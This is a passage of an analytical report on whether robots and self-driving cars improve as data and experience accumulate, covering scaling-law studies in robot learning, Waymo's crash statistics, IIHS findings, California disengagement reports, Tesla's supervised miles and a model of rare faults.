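where D is the amount of data, A sets the starting level and α (alpha) plays the part of b in an experience curve. E∞ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If the floor is zero, the error falls by 1 − 2^(−α) with each doubling of data.

When the failure rate has a floor, the exponent α describes only how fast the part above the floor shrinks. Suppose a robot fails on 6% of attempts, the floor is 5% and α is 0.4. Doubling the data removes 24% of the one percentage point above the floor, so the failure rate drops only from 6% to 5.76%. Someone who knew the exponent but not the floor would expect it to drop to about 4.5%.

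Studies also differ in what they count as error. The failure rate on a real robot is the most useful measure, but a person has to set up and watch every attempt. Many researchers therefore use the loss, which is the difference between the action a model predicts and the action a person took in a recording. A computer can calculate the loss on a huge number of recordings without moving a robot.

### A first survey of small experiments

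*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers on robot models for experiments that measured success rates at several dataset sizes. Only 13% of the papers varied data, model size or compute. Across 131 experiments on data, the average exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217, so each doubling of data cut the error by 17% at the average exponent and 14% at the median. At the median, halving the error takes about 24 times as much data.

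These figures look much like the learning rates for manufacturing cost, but the evidence for them is weak. The typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data, or just over three doublings. Sartor and Thompson concentrated on exponents between 0 and 1, which leaves out experiments where extra data made the robot worse. They also fitted a formula with three free parameters to experiments with as few as three data points. Such a curve can usually pass exactly through three points, so a close fit is poor evidence that the relation is a power law.

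In the survey, errors fell by about 24% with each doubling of data on tasks the robots had seen in training and by 10% on tasks they had not, although only 42 experiments could be clearly placed in one group or the other. The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. Robots that fail a third of the time are a long way from commercial use, and errors may not keep falling at these rates as robots get closer to it.

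### New places against repeated practice

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues tested which kind of data matters by separately varying the numbers of training environments, objects and demonstrations. They then tested each robot in new environments with new objects. The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training environments or objects. Sartor and Thompson report exponents from 0.446 to 0.844, which means that each doubling reduced the gap by 27% to 44%. When the number of environments and objects stayed fixed, extra demonstrations produced no clear power law.

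Lin and colleagues acknowledged that some error would remain however much data they added, but they left this floor out of their curves because six data points per curve were too few to estimate it. Their curves are therefore likely to be too optimistic if extended far.

The result suggests that robot-hours are a poor measure of experience. A hundred robots sorting parcels day and night in one warehouse would log 876,000 hours in a year but add only one environment to the training data. A hundred robots spread across a hundred warehouses would log the same hours and add a hundred environments. By Lin's curves, the second fleet should learn much more about working in a new warehouse, though the first might still improve in its own.

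Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* Several of them are employees of AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, and they used its GO-1 model and more than a million demonstrations recorded on one type of two-armed robot. They trained the model on some or all of these demonstrations (pre-training), then trained it a smaller amount on four test tasks (fine-tuning): wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Each version attempted each task ten times under three sets of conditions, and got partial credit for completing some of the steps.

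The average score was 0.28 without pre-training, 0.47 after pre-training on 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 on 250,000 and 0.58 on 1 million. Between 100,000 and 1 million, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 0.53 to 0.42, or about 7% per doubling. If that rate continued, halving the remaining gap would take almost ten more doublings, to nearly a billion demonstrations. The published curve is a little flatter, at 5% per doubling, because it includes the model without pre-training. Zero has no logarithm, so Shi and colleagues placed that model on the chart according to the size of its fine-tuning data.

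The choice of data mattered as much as the quantity. Shi and colleagues made three pre-training sets, each a tenth of the full collection:

- a random tenth of the places, such as kitchen counters and dining tables, gave a score of 0.33;
- the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test gave 0.36;
- a tenth of the recordings from every task gave 0.46.

The last set contained fewer examples of the skills the test required, yet it did best. Moving from the narrowest tenth of the data to the most varied tenth raised the score by 0.13, about as much as using ten times as much varied data.

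Cleaning the data also improved performance. The robots' operators had worked at different speeds, so the recordings contained the same movement with different timings. Adjusting the recordings to a consistent speed raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from 2.5 times as much pre-training data. A company that made this change while its dataset was growing could easily attribute the whole improvement to the extra hours.

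### Demanding tasks learn more slowly

Industrial customers often want a robot to do one job very accurately, in one place, thousands of times. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied this case in simulation, which let them test each model hundreds of times. The robot arm pushed a peg into a hole, stacked thin blocks or rolled a ball to a target. For each task, they varied the tolerance, such as the clearance between peg and hole, and trained models on datasets of about 200 to 2,000 demonstrations.

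The failure rate fell as a power of the data in every case, but the slope depended on the tolerance.

| Task | Loosest setting | Fall in failures per doubling | Tightest setting | Fall in failures per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | 10 mm clearance | 39% | 4 mm | 12% |
| Stacking blocks | 10 mm half-width | 16% | 4 mm | 4% |
| Rolling a ball | 200 mm target radius | 29% | 35 mm | 5% |

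A second formula describes how many demonstrations N a robot needs to reach a given success rate at tolerance P:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the tightest tolerance the system could achieve. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and the data needed grow even faster. The two sets of fitted numbers agree if the logarithms are to base 2, so log N can be read as a count of doublings. For the peg, c is 2.35 mm. Reaching 90% success then takes about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm of clearance, 300,000 at 5 mm and 28 million at 4 mm. The last two figures are extrapolations far beyond the data, but they show how modestly tightening the specification could make a feasible project impossible.

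The limit c depends on the whole system. Xu and colleagues found that adding a camera at the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered it. A company whose robots stop improving might therefore gain more from a new sensor than from another year of operation. This dependence is also a reason to be careful with a single learning rate for robots, since the same algorithm in the same simulator gave rates from 4% to 39%.

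Some of the slopes may be shallow because they were measured on robots that mostly fail. On the fitted curve, the peg robot at 4 mm tolerance still fails about 60% of the time after 2,000 demonstrations. Each combination of task, tolerance and data size also had only one training run, so chance variation in training could have shifted individual points.

### Driving data

Self-driving companies have far more hours of data than robot-arm researchers, and they have tested whether a lower loss leads to better driving. They use two kinds of evaluation. In an open-loop test, the model predicts what the car should do next without controlling it, and researchers compare the prediction with what a human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, usually in a simulator, so each action changes the situation it faces next.

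Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. They trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move. The loss fell as a power law in the computing power used for training, with a curve that suggested a floor. They then gave the models brief extra training to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell as a power law towards a floor.

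The study plots its results against computing power, however, and data and model size grew along with it. The fitted exponents imply that each time the number of training examples doubles, the best model is about 2.7 times as large and needs nearly five times the computing power. The study therefore does not show how much the driving would improve if Waymo doubled its data and trained the same model for the same time. The failure measure also counts unusually cautious trips as failures, along with crashes, so it reflects how closely the car imitates people as well as how safely it drives.

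NVIDIA's results were less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data directly, in ten steps from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their model used camera images to predict the car's path for the next three seconds. The open-loop error at the end of that path kept falling, but the last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced it by only 2.6%. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

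The fitted exponent of about 0.4 would normally mean that error falls 24% with each doubling of the data. Here it applies only to the error above the floor, which is about 7% of the total on the fitted curve by 8,192 hours. The floor depends on the model as well as the data. A larger model, with 31.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) instead of 18.4 million, matched the first model's 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours.

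The forecasts were also too optimistic. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that the smaller model would need 4,793 hours to reach the accuracy it actually reached at 8,192 hours, an underestimate of more than 40%.

Naumann and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car went before it left the road. The distance increased up to 256 hours of training data and then levelled off at around 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling through another five doublings of the data. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator's made no difference, and neither did enlarging the part of the model that plans the path.

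They explain this partly by the fact that human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so a model that copies them sees few examples of how to recover. This hardly matters in an open-loop test, where each prediction starts from the human's position, but in a closed-loop test a small error moves the car somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes a larger error. More hours of good driving add few examples of recovery.

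The two studies are hard to compare. Waymo's models received a ready-made description of the road and its users, while NVIDIA's had to interpret images, and the simulated images used in testing may have differed from the real ones used in training. Waymo also scaled model size along with data and tested on a varied set of scenarios. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that their loss tracked closed-loop results because they kept the design fixed, whereas earlier studies that found no such link had compared very different models. That may be right, but Naumann and colleagues also kept their basic design fixed as the data grew, and the link did not hold.

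| Study | What grew | Range | What fell | Exponent | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson | Training data in 131 experiments | Typically tenfold | Error rate above a floor | 0.28 average, 0.22 median | 17%, 14% |
| Lin and colleagues | Environments or objects | Six points per curve | Gap to a perfect score in new settings | 0.45 to 0.84 | 27% to 44% |
| Shi and colleagues | Pre-training demonstrations | 100,000 to 1 million | Gap to a perfect score on four tasks | 0.10 | 7% |
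| Xu and colleagues | Simulated demonstrations | About 200 to 2,000 | Failure rate | 0.06 to 0.72 | 4% to 39% |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Computing power, with data and model size | Over a hundredfold | Loss and simulated driving failures | No single figure | No single figure |
| Naumann and colleagues | Hours of driving | 16 to 8,192 hours | Error in the predicted path | 0.40 above a floor | 2.6% of total error at the last doubling |

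### Company claims

The largest robot-arm datasets belong to companies that publish little about their tests. Generalist, a robotics start-up, says it trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of manipulation data, and that prediction error on later tasks fell as a power law in the amount of pre-training. For its next model, GEN-1, it reports more than 500,000 hours of data and a 99% success rate on selected tasks.

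GEN-1 was trained on slightly less than twice as much data as GEN-0, and a new model generally brings other changes too, so comparing the two cannot give a learning rate. The success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Developers need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time. The rate also covers only "selected" tasks, and a company can choose tasks that suit its robot. Even a true 99% success rate would mean about five failures in a shift of 500 boxes, which is tolerable only if each one is easy to fix.

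### Why these are not yet experience curves

Shi and colleagues changed only the data and kept the model and the test fixed, so the improvement they measured comes from the data, apart from noise in their tests. Applying a slope measured this way to a fleet of working robots is still risky.

Researchers mostly collected the data on purpose. AgiBot's operators recorded a planned range of tasks to a common standard. In one of the largest studies of driving data, Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours from Waymo cars with safety drivers at the wheel and, to keep up the quality, left out every mile the software had driven. A working fleet instead records whatever its customers need, including long stretches in which nothing new happens.

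The order in which data arrive also affects the slope. Most scaling studies take random samples from a finished dataset, so even the smallest sample includes data from nearly every place and task. A company that adds customers one at a time starts with a few sites. In the GO-1 results, going from a random tenth of the recordings to the full dataset shrank the gap to a perfect score by 7% per doubling. Going from a tenth of the places to the full dataset shrank it by 13% per doubling, because the starting point was worse. Both routes end with the same million demonstrations and the same robot, but a company that expanded place by place would appear to learn almost twice as fast.

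Hours of data also overlap in content. Waymo's researchers cut each 30-second recording into 16-second examples that begin 1.5 seconds apart, so neighbouring examples share about 90% of their content. They list this overlap as one possible reason their loss flattened. The same problem exists on a larger scale in a fleet, where repeated trips along the same street produce similar data. Doubling the hours could add almost nothing if the new hours are like the old ones, or a great deal if they come from a new city.

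Many of the longest curves measure loss. Xu and colleagues rejected the average difference between the robot's actions and the expert's as a measure because it did not reliably track whether the robot completed the task. When a robot inserts a peg, for example, a millimetre of error does no harm halfway through the movement but can ruin the attempt at the edge of the hole, and the loss counts both errors equally. A fall in loss is most useful for comparing versions of the same model, but Naumann and colleagues found that it could mislead even then.

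### Robots that learn from their own work

Robots that train on their own attempts are a closer match to the deployment loop. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, described π*0.6, a model that learns first from demonstrations and then from its own practice. People step in to correct the robot when it goes wrong. A second model uses the recordings to estimate whether each action made success more or less likely, and the robot's model trains on all the actions, each labelled good or bad. The company tried this on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and said that practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on some of the hardest tasks.

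Practice of this kind gives the robot examples of recovering from its own mistakes, which NVIDIA's driving data lacked. An hour of it may therefore improve the robot far more than another hour of flawless demonstration. But measuring performance before and after practice gives only two points, and an experience curve needs many, spread over enough doublings of experience to show whether progress slows. Supervised practice on a fixed task also differs from ordinary work for a paying customer, where there may be nobody to correct the robot or record whether it succeeded.

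Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, go further and propose a law for such learning. Their system does not retrain its model at all. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra watches a few demonstrations and divides them into reusable steps, such as picking up the requested container. Each step goes into a library together with the conditions under which it works and a test of whether it succeeded, and a separate memory records failures and repairs. For a new task, the agent looks for steps it already has and asks for another demonstration only when something is missing. Their hypothesis has two parts:

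future error = floor + A · X^(−a)

teaching needed = another floor + B · X^(−β)

X is the robot's reusable experience. The first equation is a scaling law whose data come from the robot's own work. The second gives how much of a teacher's time each new task takes. This is close to an experience curve for capability, which can't be drawn from counts of tasks or square miles.

The proposal defines X in an unusual way. Each past episode gets a weight between 0 and 1 based on how reliable it is, how novel it is and whether the robot can find and use it again, and X is the sum of those weights. Repeating one job many times would add little to X, which fits Arrow's view of how people learn.

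The hypothesis is still largely untested. Nie and colleagues propose a suitable experiment that would freeze the models and tools, let X grow, and measure error and teaching time at a series of checkpoints. Their main evidence so far is a small simulated trial on two tasks. The robot succeeded in none of six attempts with six steps in its library, and in four of six with eight. If the larger library made no difference and every attempt were independent, all four successes would occur with the larger library by chance about 3% of the time. The added steps probably helped, but two measurements cannot determine a curve with three unknowns, and the trial did not estimate an exponent. The paper's conclusion that reusable experience lowers future error and the need for teaching is stronger than this evidence supports.

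The system's headline scores don't show how performance improves with more data. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position, layout and other conditions. Both scores are well above those of OpenVLA, an earlier open model, which scored 76.5% on LIBERO and 16.3% on LIBERO-Plus. Yet the new system failed 76 times as often on LIBERO-Plus as on LIBERO, which suggests that a near-perfect benchmark score is weak evidence of reliability in unfamiliar conditions.

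Researchers who run the full experiment will also have to agree on how to score experience. If one laboratory's X were always the square of another's, the two would report exponents that differ by a factor of two for the same robot, because error proportional to X^(−0.4) on one scale is proportional to X^(−0.2) on the other. Nie and colleagues require researchers to fix the scoring rule before they see the results, so they can't adjust it to fit. Comparing robots from different companies would also require a common rule, like the standard sunlight that manufacturers use to rate solar panels.

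## Have self-driving cars become safer as their miles accumulated?

Self-driving cars are the nearest thing to a full-scale test of robots that learn from deployment, because their operators have logged miles and crashes for years. Waymo publishes the most complete record, which covers 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles driven with no human driver on board). Its cars had far fewer injury crashes over those miles than human drivers would have had on the same streets. It is much less clear from this record whether the cars have become safer with experience.

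### Waymo's safety releases

Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved reports an injury, however minor and regardless of fault. It compares its injury crash rate with a human benchmark built from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. The benchmark leaves out freeways, adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

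The table tracks the series across releases. The first three rows come from press accounts in The Verge Today's *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency*, Understanding AI and EVMagz, and the rest come from successive versions of Waymo's page. The crash counts are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Data up to | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
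|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | About 3 | | | 85% | |
| June 2024 | 22.2 | | | | 73% | |
| June 2025 | 96 | | | | 80% | 91% |
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | 90% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 156 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 95% |

The last row comes from the release that Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, the most recent one.

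The early percentages, which seem to show the cars getting worse and then recovering, are not comparable with the later ones. Three crashes in 7.1 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2 per million, a range that includes the latest figure of 0.67. In October 2024, Waymo also began weighting the human benchmark by where its cars drive, which raised the benchmark for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). That change alone would have moved a fleet with a constant 0.8 injury crashes per million miles from 73% better than humans to 79% better. The same release counted a few crashes that Waymo had previously left out because the severity of the injuries was unknown.

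The improvement seems clearer for serious injuries, which went from 91% to 95% below the benchmark, but the counts are tiny. The published figures imply three such crashes by September 2025 and no more by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 28 over the 144 million miles in between. If Waymo's risk per mile had never changed, there would still have been about a 10% chance of all three crashes falling in the first 127 million miles. The recent count may also rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks it as unknown until it obtains them.

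### Crashes in the new miles

Because a cumulative rate responds slowly to change, the table below shows the rate for only the miles added between releases, calculated by subtracting each release's totals from the next release's. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin but leaves out Atlanta, because the March 2026 release added all of Atlanta's earlier miles at once.

| Period | New miles (millions) | New injury crashes | Per million miles | 95% range |
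|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 0.60–0.90 |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 0.43–0.93 |
| January–March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 | 0.44–0.94 |
| April–June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.34–0.78 |
| All since October 2025 | 135.5 | 82 | 0.60 | 0.48–0.75 |

The ranges show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one, assuming that crashes are independent random events, so that the number in a period follows a Poisson distribution. Older crashes whose status changed would also be counted as new here, though the release notes suggest that there are few of these.

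The injury crash rate since October 2025 is 18% lower than before, but that could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 39% fall to a 10% rise. The fleet's total mileage roughly doubled over those nine months, so the comparison also gives a rough estimate of the learning rate. The cars had 82 injury crashes in the new miles. They would have had about 100 if the rate had stayed the same, and about 60 with a learning rate of 20%.

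Fitted to the two periods, the power law that reliability engineers use has an exponent of 0.14, or a learning rate of 9% per doubling of miles. The 95% range for the learning rate runs from −5%, which would mean the cars got slightly worse, to 20%. One doubling of miles is too little data to show that the failure rate follows a power law, so this exponent describes the past nine months and is a poor basis for a forecast.

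The rate of airbag crashes changed even less. With Atlanta included, Waymo's cars were in 39 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle during the first 127.2 million miles (0.31 per million miles) and 41 during the next 144.1 million (0.28 per million miles).

### The same cities over time

The modest fall in Waymo's injury crash rate may be due more to a safer mix of streets than to better driving. The human benchmark for the four cities was 3.97 injury crashes per million miles up to September 2025, but the published totals imply about 3.4 for the miles driven since then, on a newer mix of streets. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in the new miles, compared with 81% before. Measured relative to human drivers, the learning rate is about 2%, compared with 9% when measured by the crash rate alone.

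| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles, to September 2025 | Since then | Human benchmark, to September 2025 | Since then | Fewer than benchmark, to September 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 71% | 70% |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 89% | 91% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 62% | 67% |
| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 81% | 85% |

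Phoenix is the fairest test because Waymo has driven there longest and has the most miles there. The cumulative rate of injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix was 0.58, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56 over the last four releases. The rate since September 2025 is 0.53, based on 19 crashes, with a 95% range of 0.32 to 0.83, so the data are consistent with either a real improvement or none.

Waymo's crash rate fell by far the most in San Francisco, by 45%. But the human benchmark for the new miles there was about 29% lower, so easier streets, rather than learning, could explain more than half of the improvement. In the first months of 2026, Waymo joined up its service areas around the San Francisco Bay, which moved more of its driving out of the dense city centre (Waymo, 2026).

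The benchmark is an estimate, so small changes in these percentages mean little. For example, Waymo's mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so the company cannot adjust for time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night.

### What a flat curve can hide

A flat crash rate does not prove that Waymo has stopped learning, because several things could hide an improvement.

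Waymo's rider-only data begin after the company already considered its cars safe enough to operate without safety drivers. Waymo started as a Google project in 2009, and by early 2020 it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, nearly all of them with a safety driver. Most of the steep part of its learning curve would have come in those years, but the drivers prevented many of the crashes that would have revealed it.

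Waymo also tests each new version of its software against fixed criteria before releasing it. If the cars improve, managers can use the extra margin to open harder areas rather than to lower the crash rate. Results from Atlanta, which Waymo first published in 2026, give some support to this. Its cars had five injury crashes in their first 5.4 million miles there, against about 35 for human drivers. The new car variants that Levitt and colleagues studied began with many defects, but Waymo's crash rate in Atlanta began about as far below the human benchmark as in its older cities. This suggests that much of what the cars had learned carried over. But five crashes is a small sample, and Waymo drives in a new city with safety drivers before it opens there, so the results leave out any early problems.

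Other drivers cause some of the crashes. Of the 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, in which a following driver may have hit a Waymo car. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. When Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed the 45 most serious crashes over several months of 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. As an illustration, if other road users caused 0.5 crashes per million miles that no software could avoid, and Waymo's cars caused another 0.2, halving the crashes Waymo's cars cause would reduce the total only from 0.7 to 0.6, or 14%. Careful driving prevents some crashes that another driver would have caused, so the number of unavoidable crashes is probably lower than the number that were other drivers' fault.

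The data are also too sparse to detect a moderate improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injury crashes between two periods of equal mileage, Waymo would need about 350 such crashes in the first period, and it has had 183 in total. Waymo pools the data from all its software and hardware versions because, it says, smaller groups would have less statistical power. Outsiders therefore cannot compare one version with the next.

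Crash rates can miss some improvements and failures. Waymo cars can get advice from a person over a remote link in confusing situations, and the crash rate would not change if they needed this help half as often. The Verge Today notes that robotaxis have also driven into construction zones and blocked ambulances, and these events are counted only if someone reports an injury. Waymo's cars also travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their crash record is little evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

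### An independent count

Driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The comparison counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

The researchers started with the crash reports that self-driving companies filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they used evidence such as airbags, injuries and the extent of the damage to judge whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. They judged that 22% met this standard. Waymo had 89 of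 those crashes, including 64 in about 50 million miles with no driver.

Results varied widely by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. Waymo had barely started in Austin by the end of 2024, so one or two crashes could account for the figure there. The small reduction in San Francisco is harder to explain, since Waymo reports about 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different things, and according to Waymo's release notes, California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer across all cities, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure.

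The study's judgements are independent, but its data come from crash reports that the companies wrote and mileage that Waymo volunteered. Other companies do not publish their driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, which had 50 crashes that met the police-report standard, or for Zoox, which had 10. IIHS president David Harkey said the current reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

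The study also pooled four years of data, so it did not track change over time. Comparing it with Waymo's early record provides no evidence of improvement either. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions in its first million rider-only miles that a human driver would typically have reported to the police, while the IIHS count works out to 1.3 per million over about 50 million miles. With only two events, the early rate could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per million.

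### Disengagements in California

Before there were enough driverless miles to compare crashes, people judged progress by disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to a human driver. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report them every year. Google's project, which became Waymo, and Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, drove the most test miles. Their reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles give these averages.

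| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | |
| 2016 | 5,100 | 54 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,300 |
| 2018 | 11,200 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 |
| 2022 | 17,100 | 95,900 |

Between 2016 and 2022, Cruise's disengagements per mile fell about 1,800-fold while its cumulative test miles in California grew about 400-fold. That is an exponent of 1.25, or a learning rate of 58% per doubling of cumulative miles. Waymo's figures from 2015 to 2020 give a learning rate of about 60%. Both rates are nearly double the highest that American weapons programmes achieved, even though the engineers in those programmes were looking for faults to fix.

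The cars certainly improved, since both companies later ran services without drivers, but a company could also easily raise its miles per disengagement by counting fewer takeovers. The state asked for takeovers caused by a failure of the technology or needed for safety, and each company decided which ones qualified. Google replayed takeovers in simulation and reported those the car would not have handled by itself. In 2018 Apple changed its rule partway through the reporting year to count only "important" disengagements, and its average distance between them rose from about a mile or less to roughly 2,000 miles.

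Companies could also choose where to test. Waymo's average distance between disengagements fell by almost three-quarters in 2021 as it expanded its testing on the busy streets of San Francisco, where driving was harder but gave more useful experience. A company could have raised its score by avoiding such streets and by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a Cruise founder, argued publicly in 2020 that disengagements were a poor way to judge whether a car was ready to drive alone.

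Cruise's history supports his argument. It averaged 95,900 miles per disengagement in the 2022 report, far more than Waymo. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. The disengagement data could hardly have revealed this risk, because pedestrians are so rarely trapped under cars.

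In 2025 California's regulator proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with reports of particular events, such as system failures that affect the driving, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road. The federal regulator, NHTSA, requires crash reports but no disengagement counts, and it changed its reporting rule in June 2025. According to Waymo's release notes, a crash without injuries now has to be reported only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, it involves a single vehicle, or the self-driving car struck something. Waymo expects this to leave injury and airbag crashes unaffected, but it has stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers, because no data on human drivers follow the same rule.

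### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has by far the most miles, but its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which can steer, brake and make turns in a customer's car, requires the customer to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla said that customers had driven more than a billion miles with it by spring 2024 and more than six billion by autumn 2025. That is over two and a half doublings in about eighteen months, which would in principle be enough to estimate the slope of an experience curve if there were a consistently measured failure rate.

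Tesla measures its software's failures by counting crashes. In November 2025 it said that cars using its driver-supervised software had one major collision every 5.1 million miles, compared with one every 0.7 million for the average American driver. But customers can intervene to prevent collisions, so the figure measures the software and its human supervisor together. The comparison is also skewed because customers choose when to switch the software on, and Tesla's cars are newer and have better safety equipment than the average American car. Even if the crash rate stayed steady, the software could have improved a lot, because customers may pay less attention as it gets better.

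Intervention counts come closer to measuring the software itself. Volunteers log their drives on a public website and mark a takeover as critical if it was needed to avoid danger. In 2024 they logged a critical takeover about every hundred miles with some software versions and every few hundred with others. That year AMCI Testing, a company that evaluates cars, drove a Tesla for about 1,000 miles and took over once every 13 miles on average. Much of the gap probably comes from AMCI also counting takeovers that were not critical.

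The volunteers' data are biased in ways that change over time. The contributors are enthusiasts who pick their own routes, and the first to receive a new version are not typical of all owners. Each volunteer decides which interventions count as critical, and someone who trusts the software may wait longer before stepping in. Comparisons between consecutive versions probably show the direction of progress, but an exponent fitted to these logs would also reflect changes in who was driving and where. The effect of accumulated miles is also hard to isolate, because Tesla improved its in-car computers and its models over the same period.

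Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. By mid-January 2026 the federal crash files listed 14 crashes for the service, and press estimates based on a chart from Tesla put its mileage at about 800,000. That crash rate is much higher than Waymo's injury rate, but most reported crashes are minor. IIHS found that 22% of earlier self-driving crashes were serious enough for a police report. At that share, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or roughly four per million miles, which is close to the human rate implied by the IIHS study. With only three crashes, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million, and the 2025 rule change probably raised the share of serious crashes in the files. Tesla also asks the regulator to withhold its descriptions of the crashes, which makes it hard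 for outsiders to judge how severe they were or who caused them.

A single experience curve in miles would fit Waymo and Tesla badly. Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver after about 20 million test miles, while Tesla still had a human monitor in its robotaxis after several billion supervised miles. The companies use different sensors and maps, and Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared, whereas Tesla's customers can use its software on almost any road.

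## How do rare events limit the returns from more experience?

Engineers find and fix common faults early in a fleet's life. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes more driving to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures. Self-driving engineers call these the long tail, meaning the many kinds of events that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. The number of rare faults determines how much the next doubling of experience will help.

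### A model of rare faults

Imagine a system with many types of fault. Each type causes failures at random moments, at its own average rate of r per hour, and engineers remove it from the whole fleet the first time it appears. The chance that a given type has not yet appeared after T hours is e^(−r·T), so the expected failure rate at that point is

F(T) = sum over all fault types of r · e^(−r·T)

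If every type is equally common, the failure rate F falls exponentially. With 100 types that each occur once in 1,000 hours, the system initially fails once every 10 hours. The rate falls to 37% of its initial value after 1,000 hours and to below 1% after 5,000. This is much faster than an experience curve, because each doubling of experience cuts the failure rate by a larger percentage than the one before.

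Real faults differ widely in how often they occur. Let the number of types with a rate near r be proportional to r^(−(1+g)), where g is between 0 and 1. The sum then becomes an integral:

F(T) ∝ ∫ r · r^(−(1+g)) · e^(−r·T) dr ∝ T^(−(1−g))

Substituting u = r·T in the integral gives a constant times a power of T, which is an experience curve with an exponent of 1 − g. If g is 0.68, the exponent is 0.32 and the failure rate falls by 20% each time the hours double.

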